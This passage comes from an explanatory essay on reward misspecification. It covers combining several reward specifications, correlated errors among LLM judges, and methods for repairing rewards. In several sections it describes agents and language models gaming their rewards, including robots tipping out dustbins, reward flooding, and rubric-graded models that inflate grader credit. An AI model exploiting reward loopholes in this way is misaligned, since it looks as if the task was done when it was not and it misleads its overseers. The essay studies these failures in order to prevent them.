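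The true figures could be even higher, because most of the participants reasoned in the same way. Booth and colleagues had them think aloud and sorted their remarks into themes. In 83% of the sessions, the participant ranked how good each state was and chose numbers to match. Participant P25, for example, gave the maximum reward to being neither hungry nor thirsty, the minimum to being both, and values in between to the other two states, with only hungry higher than only thirsty. But an agent maximises the sum of its rewards, so a modest reward that it can collect on every step may be worth more than a large one that takes many steps to reach. Only 30% of the participants remarked on how rewards accumulate. The researchers conclude that this was the main cause of invalid rewards.

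Knowing about the problem did not always prevent it. P23 warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent collect points at the water instead of looking for food, but P23's own reward gives 0.5 points for that state. The reward is valid when food and water are in adjacent corners, but in the hardest layout the best policy under it is to stay at the water and remain hungry.

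Two writers can fail in the same layout without sharing a loophole, however. A submission is invalid if the agent eats even slightly less under its best policy than it could, whatever the reason. Participant P5 noticed that they had penalised the hungry and thirsty state so heavily that the walk back to the water would deter the agent. A reward of [−1, 0, 0, 1] has this fault. It gives no reward for standing at the water, so it has no loophole there, but it underrates the trips for food. With a long walk, the agent stays at the water under both this reward and P23's, for opposite reasons. Taking the minimum can correct P23's mistake if another specification scores standing at the water properly, but it can't correct the underrated trips, because it never raises a score that is too low.

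### The minimum of two submitted rewards

The rewards of P23 and P25 show both problems. The table gives the four numbers for each, along with several ways of taking the minimum at each step. The last column shows the agent's best policy in the hardest layouts.

| Reward | Hungry and thirsty | Only hungry | Only thirsty | Neither | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P23 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Stay at the water |
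| P25 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1 | Stay at the water |
| Minimum of P23 and P25 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1 | Stay at the water |
| The same, after rescaling both to 0–1 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 1 | Stay at the water |
| Sparse reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Fetch food |
| Minimum of all three, as written | −1 | 0 | −0.35 | 1 | Stay at the water |
| Minimum of all three, after rescaling | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | Fetch food |

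P25's reward is never higher than P23's, so the minimum of the two is P25's reward. This holds whether the designer takes the lowest reward at each step, the lowest return on each trajectory or the lowest expected return. The best policy for P25's reward is to drink forever, which earns 0.3 points a step, or 60 over an episode.

Part of the problem could be that the two authors used different scales. P25's numbers range from −1 to 1, while P23's start at −0.05. If each reward is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, P25's is no longer the lower one everywhere, but the agent still earns about 0.52 points a step for standing at the water. Fetching food from nine steps away earns about 0.4, by a rough calculation. After rescaling, both authors' rewards make being hungry but not thirsty worth at least about half as much as the goal, so no rule that picks between the two numbers can bring that value down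 to zero.

With the sparse reward added to the set, the agent no longer earns points for standing at the water. After rescaling, it earns points under the combined reward only by eating. Each successful step of eating is worth about 0.93 points on average, whatever else the agent does, because it has the same 10% chance of becoming thirsty each time it eats. The policy that maximises the combined reward is therefore the one that maximises the time without hunger.

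Without rescaling, P25's penalty for being hungry and thirsty remains at full strength. Rough arithmetic for the 16-step layout, ignoring discounting, suggests that this is enough to keep the agent at the water. An agent that sets out for the food has a 19% chance of arriving before it becomes thirsty. If it does, it can eat for about ten steps and gain about 9 points, but it loses 16 on the thirsty walk back. More often it becomes thirsty on the way out, turns back and loses about 7 points. It loses nothing by standing at the water, so it never leaves. P23 and P25 probably worked on the smaller grid, where the longest walk is nine steps. The trip loses points there too, though fewer.

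The maximin guarantee holds in this example but is worthless. One of the three specifications is the true reward, so the minimum is never higher than the true reward. The agent's policy is therefore guaranteed a true return of at least 0, and the agent gets exactly 0, because P25's penalties make the good policy look worse than doing nothing.

Taking the lowest total over the whole episode would be less severe than taking the minimum at each step. The agent could offset the penalties for its trips with points collected under P25's formula by standing at the water. By the same rough arithmetic, it would spend nearly half its time fetching food. In the Lavaland comparison, the minimum at each step did better than the minimum over a trajectory, but no candidate there penalised a journey the robot had to make.

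A designer who already had the sparse reward would not need the other two. Since 97% of the participants shaped their rewards, a small set of submissions would probably not contain the sparse reward.

Asking someone to compare whole episodes can expose errors like P25's. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) propose a score that measures how closely a reward function's ranking of pairs of trajectories agrees with a person's, from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). With food and water far apart, P25's formula would rank an episode of drinking above one of fetching food, which few people would do. Eleven practitioners chose between ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty, and their rate of picking one that trained a good agent rose by 41% when they saw the score. The improvement depends on a person who can recognise good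 behaviour.

### A proposal to combine such rewards

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley's Manifund proposal to combine rewards from several practitioners would use the same data. They hypothesize that the rewards will have "largely uncorrelated errors".

The researchers would compare an agent that acts on the combined rewards with ordinary agents, each trained on one practitioner's reward. They would use environments with a known true reward and hide it from the agents during training. One of the main questions is which rule for combining the rewards works best, and the candidates include maximin, the mean and the median, with or without outliers, and the social-welfare functions that economists use to measure fairness. They also plan to handle differences in scale between the rewards.

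The first tests would use the rewards that Booth and colleagues collected. With full funding, the researchers would then recruit about 100 people online to write rewards for a more complex task. They also want to try sets of rewards written by language models.

The proposal says that strongly correlated errors could make the project fail, but calls this "very unlikely" based on the analysis by Booth and colleagues. If anything, that analysis suggests that errors are correlated, since more than half of the participants failed in the same layout and most of them used the same flawed method of choosing numbers. But it does not establish a strong correlation, because writers who fail in the same layout may have made different errors.

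These failure rates also suggest that the rules will not do equally well. If writers fail independently within a layout, a majority of five writers is wrong 3.5% of the time in the easiest layout, compared with 17% for a single writer. In the hardest layout, a majority is wrong 56% of the time, slightly more than the 53% for a single writer. The median has the same weakness. Under maximin, a single severe penalty like P25's can stop the agent from doing the task.

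Booth and colleagues also found that a reward that works with one learning algorithm often fails with another. One reward kept agents free of hunger for a total of 232,055 steps of training with one algorithm and for 107 with another. When they ranked 107 valid rewards by how well agents learned from them, the rankings for different algorithms were mostly uncorrelated. Each participant also chose a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, and the validity test used that choice. A test of combined rewards would train an agent with only one algorithm and one discount factor, so some rewards might fail in it even though they were valid with the settings their writers chose.

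The project's Manifund page lists no results, and a search of preprints from 2025 onwards found none. The hypothesis is therefore still untested, although Booth and colleagues have published their data and code.

### Reward functions written by language models

A language model can write a dozen reward functions in a few minutes, so it is an obvious source of extra specifications. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined what goes wrong with these functions. They mainly used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to write shaped rewards for agents in grid worlds and simulated robots.

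The most damaging fault they describe, which they call reward flooding, resembles P25's. It occurs when small rewards on every step add up to more than the reward for finishing. In one task, the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One generated function gave 0.02 points for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, reaching the goal only about 5% of the time. People and a language model thus made much the same mistake about how small rewards add up, though they worked on different tasks and had no contact.

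The other common fault was misunderstanding the interface, such as using the wrong number for an action. When the prompt fully described all the actions and data fields, every reward function passed an automatic check for invalid actions and undocumented fields.

Drafts by the same model can differ a good deal in quality. On the key-and-door task, agents trained on a single draft succeeded 58.3% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47.3 points across ten runs, so most runs nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. A separate analysis attributed 96% of the variation, with a wide margin of error, to differences between the generated rewards and very little to luck in training. Picking the best of several drafts therefore helped, but the researchers picked it by measuring how often agents reached the goal, which a designer can do only where success is easy to check. Combining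 drafts without such a check is harder, and the study did not test it.

Nobody appears to have measured how often different language models write the same loophole into a reward function. Wang and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but they tested whether feedback improves each model's rewards and did not look for shared errors. The closest measurements are of models that answer questions or judge other models' answers.

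### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs agreed on 60% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, and after accounting for this, more accurate models still shared more of their errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though neither company has announced a connection.

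Random guessing is a lenient standard, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Errors in the test can also be counted as errors by the models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models answered incorrectly. All 37 chose the same wrong option on one of these questions, and 36 did on six others. In at least some cases, the models agreed because the test was flawed.

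In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) use a stricter standard. For each pair among 38 recent models, they use the other 36 to estimate how likely models are to choose each wrong answer to a question, then calculate how often the pair would agree on a wrong answer by chance. Their measure is 0 if the pair agrees no more often than that, and 1 if it agrees as often as possible. On average, pairs still shared more errors than expected by chance.

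Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to predict which pairs of models would share errors. They collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed each pair's answers separately and together. Compressing two texts together saves more space if they follow similar patterns. After removing the part of this similarity that comes from how often each character occurs, they compared it with the models' errors on ten unrelated sets of test questions. The measure of shared errors fell 48%, from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different. When pairs were instead compared by the meaning of their answers, the measure barely changed, from 0.141 for the most similar to 0.139 for the most different. By analogy, two reward functions could look different and still have the same loophole. The result is a correlation, though, and they did not test whether choosing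 dissimilar models makes a group more reliable.

Judging which of two answers is better is closer to what a reward does. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. They were right on about 92% of the comparisons, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. When one was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time, 7.7 times as often as if their errors were independent. The three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges based on smaller models were right much less often, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.21, which made them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

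The difficulty of the comparisons does not seem to explain why the leading models' errors overlap. Adjusting for how hard each comparison was for the smaller models left the correlation almost unchanged on one dataset and reduced it slightly on another. Some of the correlation could come from mistakes in the reference labels, because any good judge would appear to be wrong where the label is wrong.

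Adding five smaller judges to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups shared few errors. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. Adding weaker judges to a vote can lower its accuracy even when they make different errors from the stronger ones.

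The relevant figure for the minimum is how often every judge is wrong on the same item. Kohli reports that in the panel of nine, a single judge was wrong on about 32% of the items on average, and all nine were wrong on 5.1%, about a sixth as many. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item in a thousand.

Kohli's data also suggest that a shared habit is one cause. About half of the errors on the items that all nine judges got wrong were false judgments that one sentence contradicted the other. Differences between items in how much human annotators disagreed explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall compared with independent judges, or 13.5% when the items were divided more finely.

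### Ensembles of learned reward models

Researchers had already met this problem with reward models learned from human preferences. The members of an ensemble often start from one pretrained language model and differ only in their later training, so they can all inherit its errors. The 2023 experiments found that ensembles reduce overoptimisation without removing it, and a 2026 survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, gives the same assessment. The recent *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the random seed helps little. Two judges trained from the same base model with different seeds had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and the second seed was worth only 0.11 of an independent judge. Written specifications have the advantage of being readable. Anyone who compares P23's and P25's four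 numbers can see that both reward the agent for being hungry, whereas a flaw shared by several learned models usually shows only in what they reward.

### Rubrics and their graders

Rubric-based rewards combine written specifications with language-model judges. A rubric lists weighted criteria for a good answer, and a language model, called the grader, decides which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models this way on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the results against the same rubrics.

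With the weak grader, the reward kept rising in training while the panel's scores levelled off. The researchers took the criteria that the model's grader newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. For medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

The weak grader wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the other, but both made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. Across all the runs, two for each grader, 36% of the mistakes gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. Another 35% gave credit for something the answer didn't say, and 29% accepted content that was only loosely related. This is weaker evidence of dependence than an error correlation, because two graders can make the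 same kind of mistake on different answers. But training will favour answers that lead to these mistakes, and those answers are likely to mislead both graders.

A better grader cannot make up for what the rubric leaves out. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports another comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues. Grading by the rubric favoured the trained model over the original on 85.8% of prompts, while judges who did not see the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. Criteria for whether an answer contains a particular statement carried 90.2% of the rubric's weight. Training raised the share of these criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, mainly because its answers became longer and contained more claims, but they also became less factually correct and less concise. More graders using the same rubric would have had little basis for scoring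 the answers lower, because the rubric gave so little weight to what the answers got wrong.

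## Making specifications err differently, and using their disagreement

To get specifications with different errors, a designer has to work out what the people writing the specifications have in common and change it. Software engineers call this forced diversity.

### Changing what the authors have in common

| What the designer varies | Common cause this removes | What all the authors can still get wrong |
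|---|---|---|
| Information and sensors | Everyone measures what is easiest to measure, such as dirt in the bag | Anything no sensor registers, such as a broken vase |
| Form of the specification | Everyone makes the same mistake about how small rewards add up | An event that nobody thought of |
| Training environment | Everyone pictures the same room without a dustbin | Something absent from every room, or present and overlooked |
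| Examples and drafts | Everyone copies the same formula | Special cases that are hard for anyone |

For the cleaning robot, the designer could give one author the scales that weigh the bag and another only photographs of the floor. The second author, knowing nothing about the bag, could not write A's formula or C's. B's formula, which was written from photographs, has the rug loophole instead, so changing the sensor replaces one error with another. This still helps, because only one formula has to be right about each behaviour for the minimum to work.

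Specifications can also take different forms. One author might write a score, another a constraint, another a checklist for the end of the shift, and another a test of the outcome, such as wiping the floor with a white cloth. A constraint that the room must never contain more loose dirt than it did in the morning has no running total for the robot to inflate, and it rules out tipping the dustbin. The designer can discard every behaviour that breaks the constraint and take the minimum of the other scores for the rest. The constraint should not go into the minimum as a number. If obeying it scores 0 and breaking it scores −100, no behaviour has a minimum above 0, and collecting ten units ties with waiting all day. A strict constraint can still forbid something good. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that brakes hard, which is uncomfortable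 for the passengers but justified if there has been an accident ahead.

None of these changes removes a shared misunderstanding of the goal. Suppose the householder has asthma and wants less dust in the air, but the brief says "clean the room". Four authors with different sensors, forms, rooms and examples could all reward a robot that sweeps the floor but fills the air with dust. Having each author question the householder separately, instead of starting from the same brief, would help unless the householder forgets to tell any of them about the asthma.

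*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a way to conduct such an interview. The designer lists the task's objectives and asks why each one matters, until the answers reach fundamental objectives. For a car, avoiding tolls and taking fuel-efficient routes both serve to minimise cost. The designer then chooses measurable quantities for each fundamental objective. Where an agent could game these quantities, Shi and Knox advise choosing a set varied enough that the agent could game all of them at once only by doing roughly what the designer wanted.

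They do not test this advice, and the next step of their method can undo it. To reduce measurement, the method drops any quantity whose causes the reward already covers. If the designer's diagram of causes shows collecting dirt as the only thing that affects the state of the floor, the method keeps the count of dirt collected and drops the measurement of the floor. The resulting reward is A's formula. The floor measurement would have been useful because the diagram left out the dustbin.

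### Asking the designer to compare rewards

When A gives the dustbin routine 99 points and B gives it −901, the minimum is −901. The designer can also use the disagreement to identify behavior that needs checking, and a person who watches the robot tip out the dustbin can immediately tell which score is wrong.

Mindermann and colleagues developed Active Inverse Reward Design to choose such questions automatically. The program repeatedly offers the designer a short list of rewards, and the designer picks the one that produces the best behaviour in the training environment. After each answer, the program updates its posterior over the true reward as in ordinary IRD.

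The program selects the list with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | true reward)

H is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the answer is. It is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The average is over the possible rewards, weighted by the probabilities the program currently assigns them. Subtracting this average removes the unpredictability that would remain even if the true reward were known, because a question that the designer can answer only by guessing is useless.

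For example, suppose the program assigns equal probability to two possibilities, that tipping out dirt is harmless and that it loses a point per unit. Suppose also that the designer always picks the reward that leads to better behaviour, and chooses at random if two rewards lead to the same behaviour.

| Rewards offered | Room | H(answer) | Average H(answer given the true reward) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
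| One ignores tipping, one penalises it | With dustbin | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| A's formula and C's formula | With dustbin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One ignores tipping, one penalises it | Without dustbin | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Plain IRD infers only which behaviour the designer considers best in training, but having the designer choose from a short list of rewards can also show how they compare behaviours that are not the best. In the flight-booking example, Alice's formula led to a $7 nonstop flight, which revealed nothing about her view of overnight flights. The program offers her two rewards that both ignore stops, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She prefers the $7 flight to both, but choosing the $8 one shows that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight.

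Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers on two tasks, choosing among 100 flights and moving around a grid with 20 hot or cold objects. With randomly chosen short lists, regret in new environments fell below that of plain IRD after as few as five questions. Plain IRD did better on the first question, because choosing from every possible reward gives more information at the start. Lists chosen by information gain did substantially better than random ones and often identified the true reward completely.

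Finding the best list takes a lot of computation because there are about 75 million ways to choose five rewards from a pool of 100. The program instead adds one reward at a time, which takes about 500 evaluations. In the experiments, this worked as well as searching 10,000 random lists. But no real person answered the questions, so the results don't show how accurately people would choose.

The second and third rows of the table show the limit of asking about disagreements. A and C both lead to the dustbin, so comparing them never prompts a question about whether tipping is acceptable. In a room without a dustbin, a formula that penalises tipping looks the same as one that doesn't. The questions therefore have to cover environments that nobody has tested.

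### Proposing environments where the reward may fail

Assisted Reward Design, a method by He and Dragan, chooses the environment instead of the list of rewards. The designer writes a reward for the environments considered so far, and the program infers a posterior over the true reward. It then samples new environments, estimates how much it would learn from the designer's reward for each, and proposes the most informative one. The designer either revises the reward so that it also works in the new environment or writes a separate one for it, as in the divide-and-conquer method.

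This can reveal a loophole that all the formulas share. If A and C both worked in rooms without dustbins, their formulas agree, but the posterior still includes some rewards that penalise tipping. Those rewards lead to different behaviour from the others once there is a dustbin, so the program has a reason to propose a room with one. If A and C had already tested their robots in such a room and carelessly approved, the posterior would assign high probability to tipping being fine, and the program would have little reason to ask again.

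He and Dragan tested the method on a simple driving task, in which a car has to move into the leftmost lane past traffic cones and other cars. With simulated designers, it gave lower regret than picking environments at random or picking the most crowded ones. Crowded roads were often less useful because earlier rewards already worked on them. One environment the method proposed was a fairly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward made the car crash.

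They also asked 14 robotics experts from their own university to design rewards over four rounds. There was no true reward to compare with, so they wrote seven checks for behaviour such as colliding, leaving the road or stopping. Their method led to the fewest violations on average in held-out environments. It also found failures that broke none of the checks, so a search for violations alone would not have found them. The experts rated these failures, such as narrowly missing another car, among the worst.

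The program can propose only environments that somebody has made available to it. In this study, it could move the cones and other cars, so it could never have proposed an icy road. He and Dragan warn that the robot may fail in unanticipated ways if the development environments do not cover those it will meet in use.

### Repairing a written reward

Another approach is to look at whatever the agent does under the current reward, whether or not any specifications disagree about it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward and learn a correction to add to it. Their method needs a reference policy, which might be an existing controller or an imitation of a few human demonstrations. It repeats four steps:

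1. Train an agent on the written reward plus the current correction.
2. Pair trajectories from this agent with trajectories from the reference policy.
3. Ask a person which trajectory in each pair is better.
4. Fit a new correction to all the answers so far.

Many corrections would fit the same answers. Suppose the reference policy collects the ten units and waits, while A's agent tips out the dustbin. A's formula gives the reference 10 points and A's agent 99, but the person prefers the reference. The correction could add more than 89 points to collecting or deduct more than 89 from tipping. The method favours the deduction, on the grounds that harmful errors in written rewards are usually overestimates. It also favours leaving the reward unchanged on pairs that the formula already ranks correctly. It weakens both preferences over successive rounds in case they are wrong.

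The method matched or beat every alternative tested on four tasks with known loopholes, including the traffic and epidemic simulations that Pan and colleagues used. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and other ways of correcting the written reward. The method also needed substantially fewer comparisons to find good policies, and its final agent did better than the reference policy on every task.

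A program generated the preferences from the true reward, so apart from some random noise, the simulated person could always recognise a hacked trajectory. Even then, the repair was incomplete on one task, blood sugar control. When the researchers trained an agent for longer on the repaired reward, its true performance eventually got worse. The comparisons had corrected the errors that earlier agents exploited, but with more training the agent apparently found others.

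### Giving one specification priority

If the designer trusts one specification more than the others, the agent can earn credit from the others only when it satisfies the trusted one. Li and colleagues call this Trust-Anchored Gating. With two rewards that are each 0 or 1, the combined reward is

trusted × (1 + λ × other) / (1 + λ)

They set λ to 1. A response then earns 0 if it fails the trusted reward, 0.5 if it satisfies only that one, and 1 if it satisfies both. This removes the incentive that made averaging fail in their experiments, where a model could earn credit for a short wrong answer. They prove that, in their simplified model of training, the proper attempt always prevails if the trusted reward is the one for correctness.

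The table shows the share of new problems that models solved in at least one of four attempts. The second reward was for a negative answer in mathematics, or for a program that finished within 60 or 3 milliseconds.

| Second reward | Model size | Correctness only | Average | Trusted correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative answer | 1.7B | 0.481 | 0.026 | 0.494 |
| Negative answer | 4B | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.632 |
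| Under 60 ms | 1.7B | 0.325 | 0.096 | 0.355 |
| Under 60 ms | 4B | 0.593 | 0.350 | 0.595 |
| Under 3 ms | 1.7B | 0.325 | 0.000 | 0.335 |
| Under 3 ms | 4B | 0.593 | 0.108 | 0.585 |

The second reward still had some influence where it was compatible with correctness. When it favoured short responses, the two models' solutions became 33% and 44% shorter than with correctness alone, and the share of problems they solved fell by three to five percentage points.

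The method becomes less safe if the trusted specification has a loophole. Suppose the designer trusts A's formula, uses B's as the other reward, and counts 10 points or more as a pass. Collecting the ten units passes both and earns 1, while tipping out the dustbin passes only A and earns 0.5. If trying to collect the units succeeds only 40% of the time and otherwise fails both, it earns 0.4 on average, so the robot earns more by tipping, which would have earned 0 under the minimum.

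Raising λ reduces this risk. At λ = 9, tipping earns only 0.1, and as λ grows the combined reward approaches the minimum. At λ = 0, only the trusted formula counts. λ therefore reflects how far the designer trusts one formula over the other, but no value of λ helps if both formulas have the same loophole. If the trusted formula wrongly rejects a good behaviour, it earns nothing at any λ.

Li and colleagues also propose a way to choose which reward to trust. They train a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps and trust the reward whose copy moves least from the original, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence per token of the copy's own responses. The idea is that shortcuts are usually things the original model almost never did, so learning one requires a large change. In mathematics, the copies trained on the second reward moved 2.8 to 23 times as far as those trained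 on correctness, and in programming 12 to 21 times as far, so the rule chose correctness every time.

The rule can fail when the shortcut is common and the proper behaviour is rare. In Li and colleagues' simple model, the divergence of a fully trained copy is −log p, where p is how often the original model already behaved that way. If the original solves a problem properly 1% of the time and takes the shortcut 30% of the time, the divergences are 4.6 and 1.2, so the rule favours the reward with the shortcut because its divergence is smaller. They acknowledge that a small change does not guarantee agreement with the true reward. They also had a reward that compared answers with known solutions, which someone choosing between A, B and C does not have.

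### Scoring each agent under the other specifications

Before relying on several specifications, a designer can measure how much their failures overlap. The designer trains an agent on each specification, scores its behaviour under all the others, and has a person review every run. A specification catches a failure if it scores the behaviour below an ordinary routine the designer already knows is acceptable.

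Suppose the designer tries A's, B's and C's formulas in twenty rooms (the numbers here are invented). The robots trained on A and C tip out the dustbin in twelve rooms, and the robot trained on B hides dirt under the rug in nine. In three other rooms, the quickest route to the dirt leads through a vase, and all three robots break it.

| Robot trained on | Failures found by the reviewer | Missed by A | Missed by B | Missed by C | Missed by all three |
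|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 15 | 3 | 15 | 3 |
| B | 12 | 3 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 15 | 15 | 3 | 15 | 3 |

Each formula misses every failure of the robot trained on it, because training selected those behaviours for their high scores. B catches twelve of the fifteen failures from training on A, and A catches nine of the twelve from training on B, so the two are worth combining. A and C catch none of each other's failures, so either could replace the other.

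All three formulas miss nine of the 42 failures. All nine occur because no formula penalizes broken vases, so adding that penalty would address them. But the reviewer finds these failures only by watching runs that every formula approves. A designer who saved time by reviewing only the runs on which the formulas disagreed would have counted no shared failures.

Even with a full review, the count is only a lower bound. An agent trained on one formula shows the behaviour that scores best under that formula, so the review may miss a lower-scoring loophole that all the formulas share. Suppose some trick earns 40 points under all three formulas, but A and C give 99 to the dustbin and B gives 60 to a loophole of its own. None of the three robots would use the trick. A robot trained on the minimum of the three scores would use it if the dustbin and B's loophole each had a minimum below 40. The designer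 should therefore also train an agent on the combined score and review what it does.

Twenty rooms are also too few to find rare problems. If a shared loophole exists in 1% of rooms, there is an 82% chance that none of the twenty has it. A 95% chance of including at least one such room would require 299 rooms. A stronger agent might also find loopholes that the test agents could not reach.

Reviewers miss failures too. A second reviewer can help estimate how many, by a method biologists use to count animals. If one reviewer finds eight failures, another finds six, and four are on both lists, the estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12, although they found only ten between them. But the calculation assumes that the reviewers miss failures independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, their lists overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate is too low. For example, if both reviewers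 think that cleaning the room means filling the bag, neither would report the robot for tipping out the dustbin.
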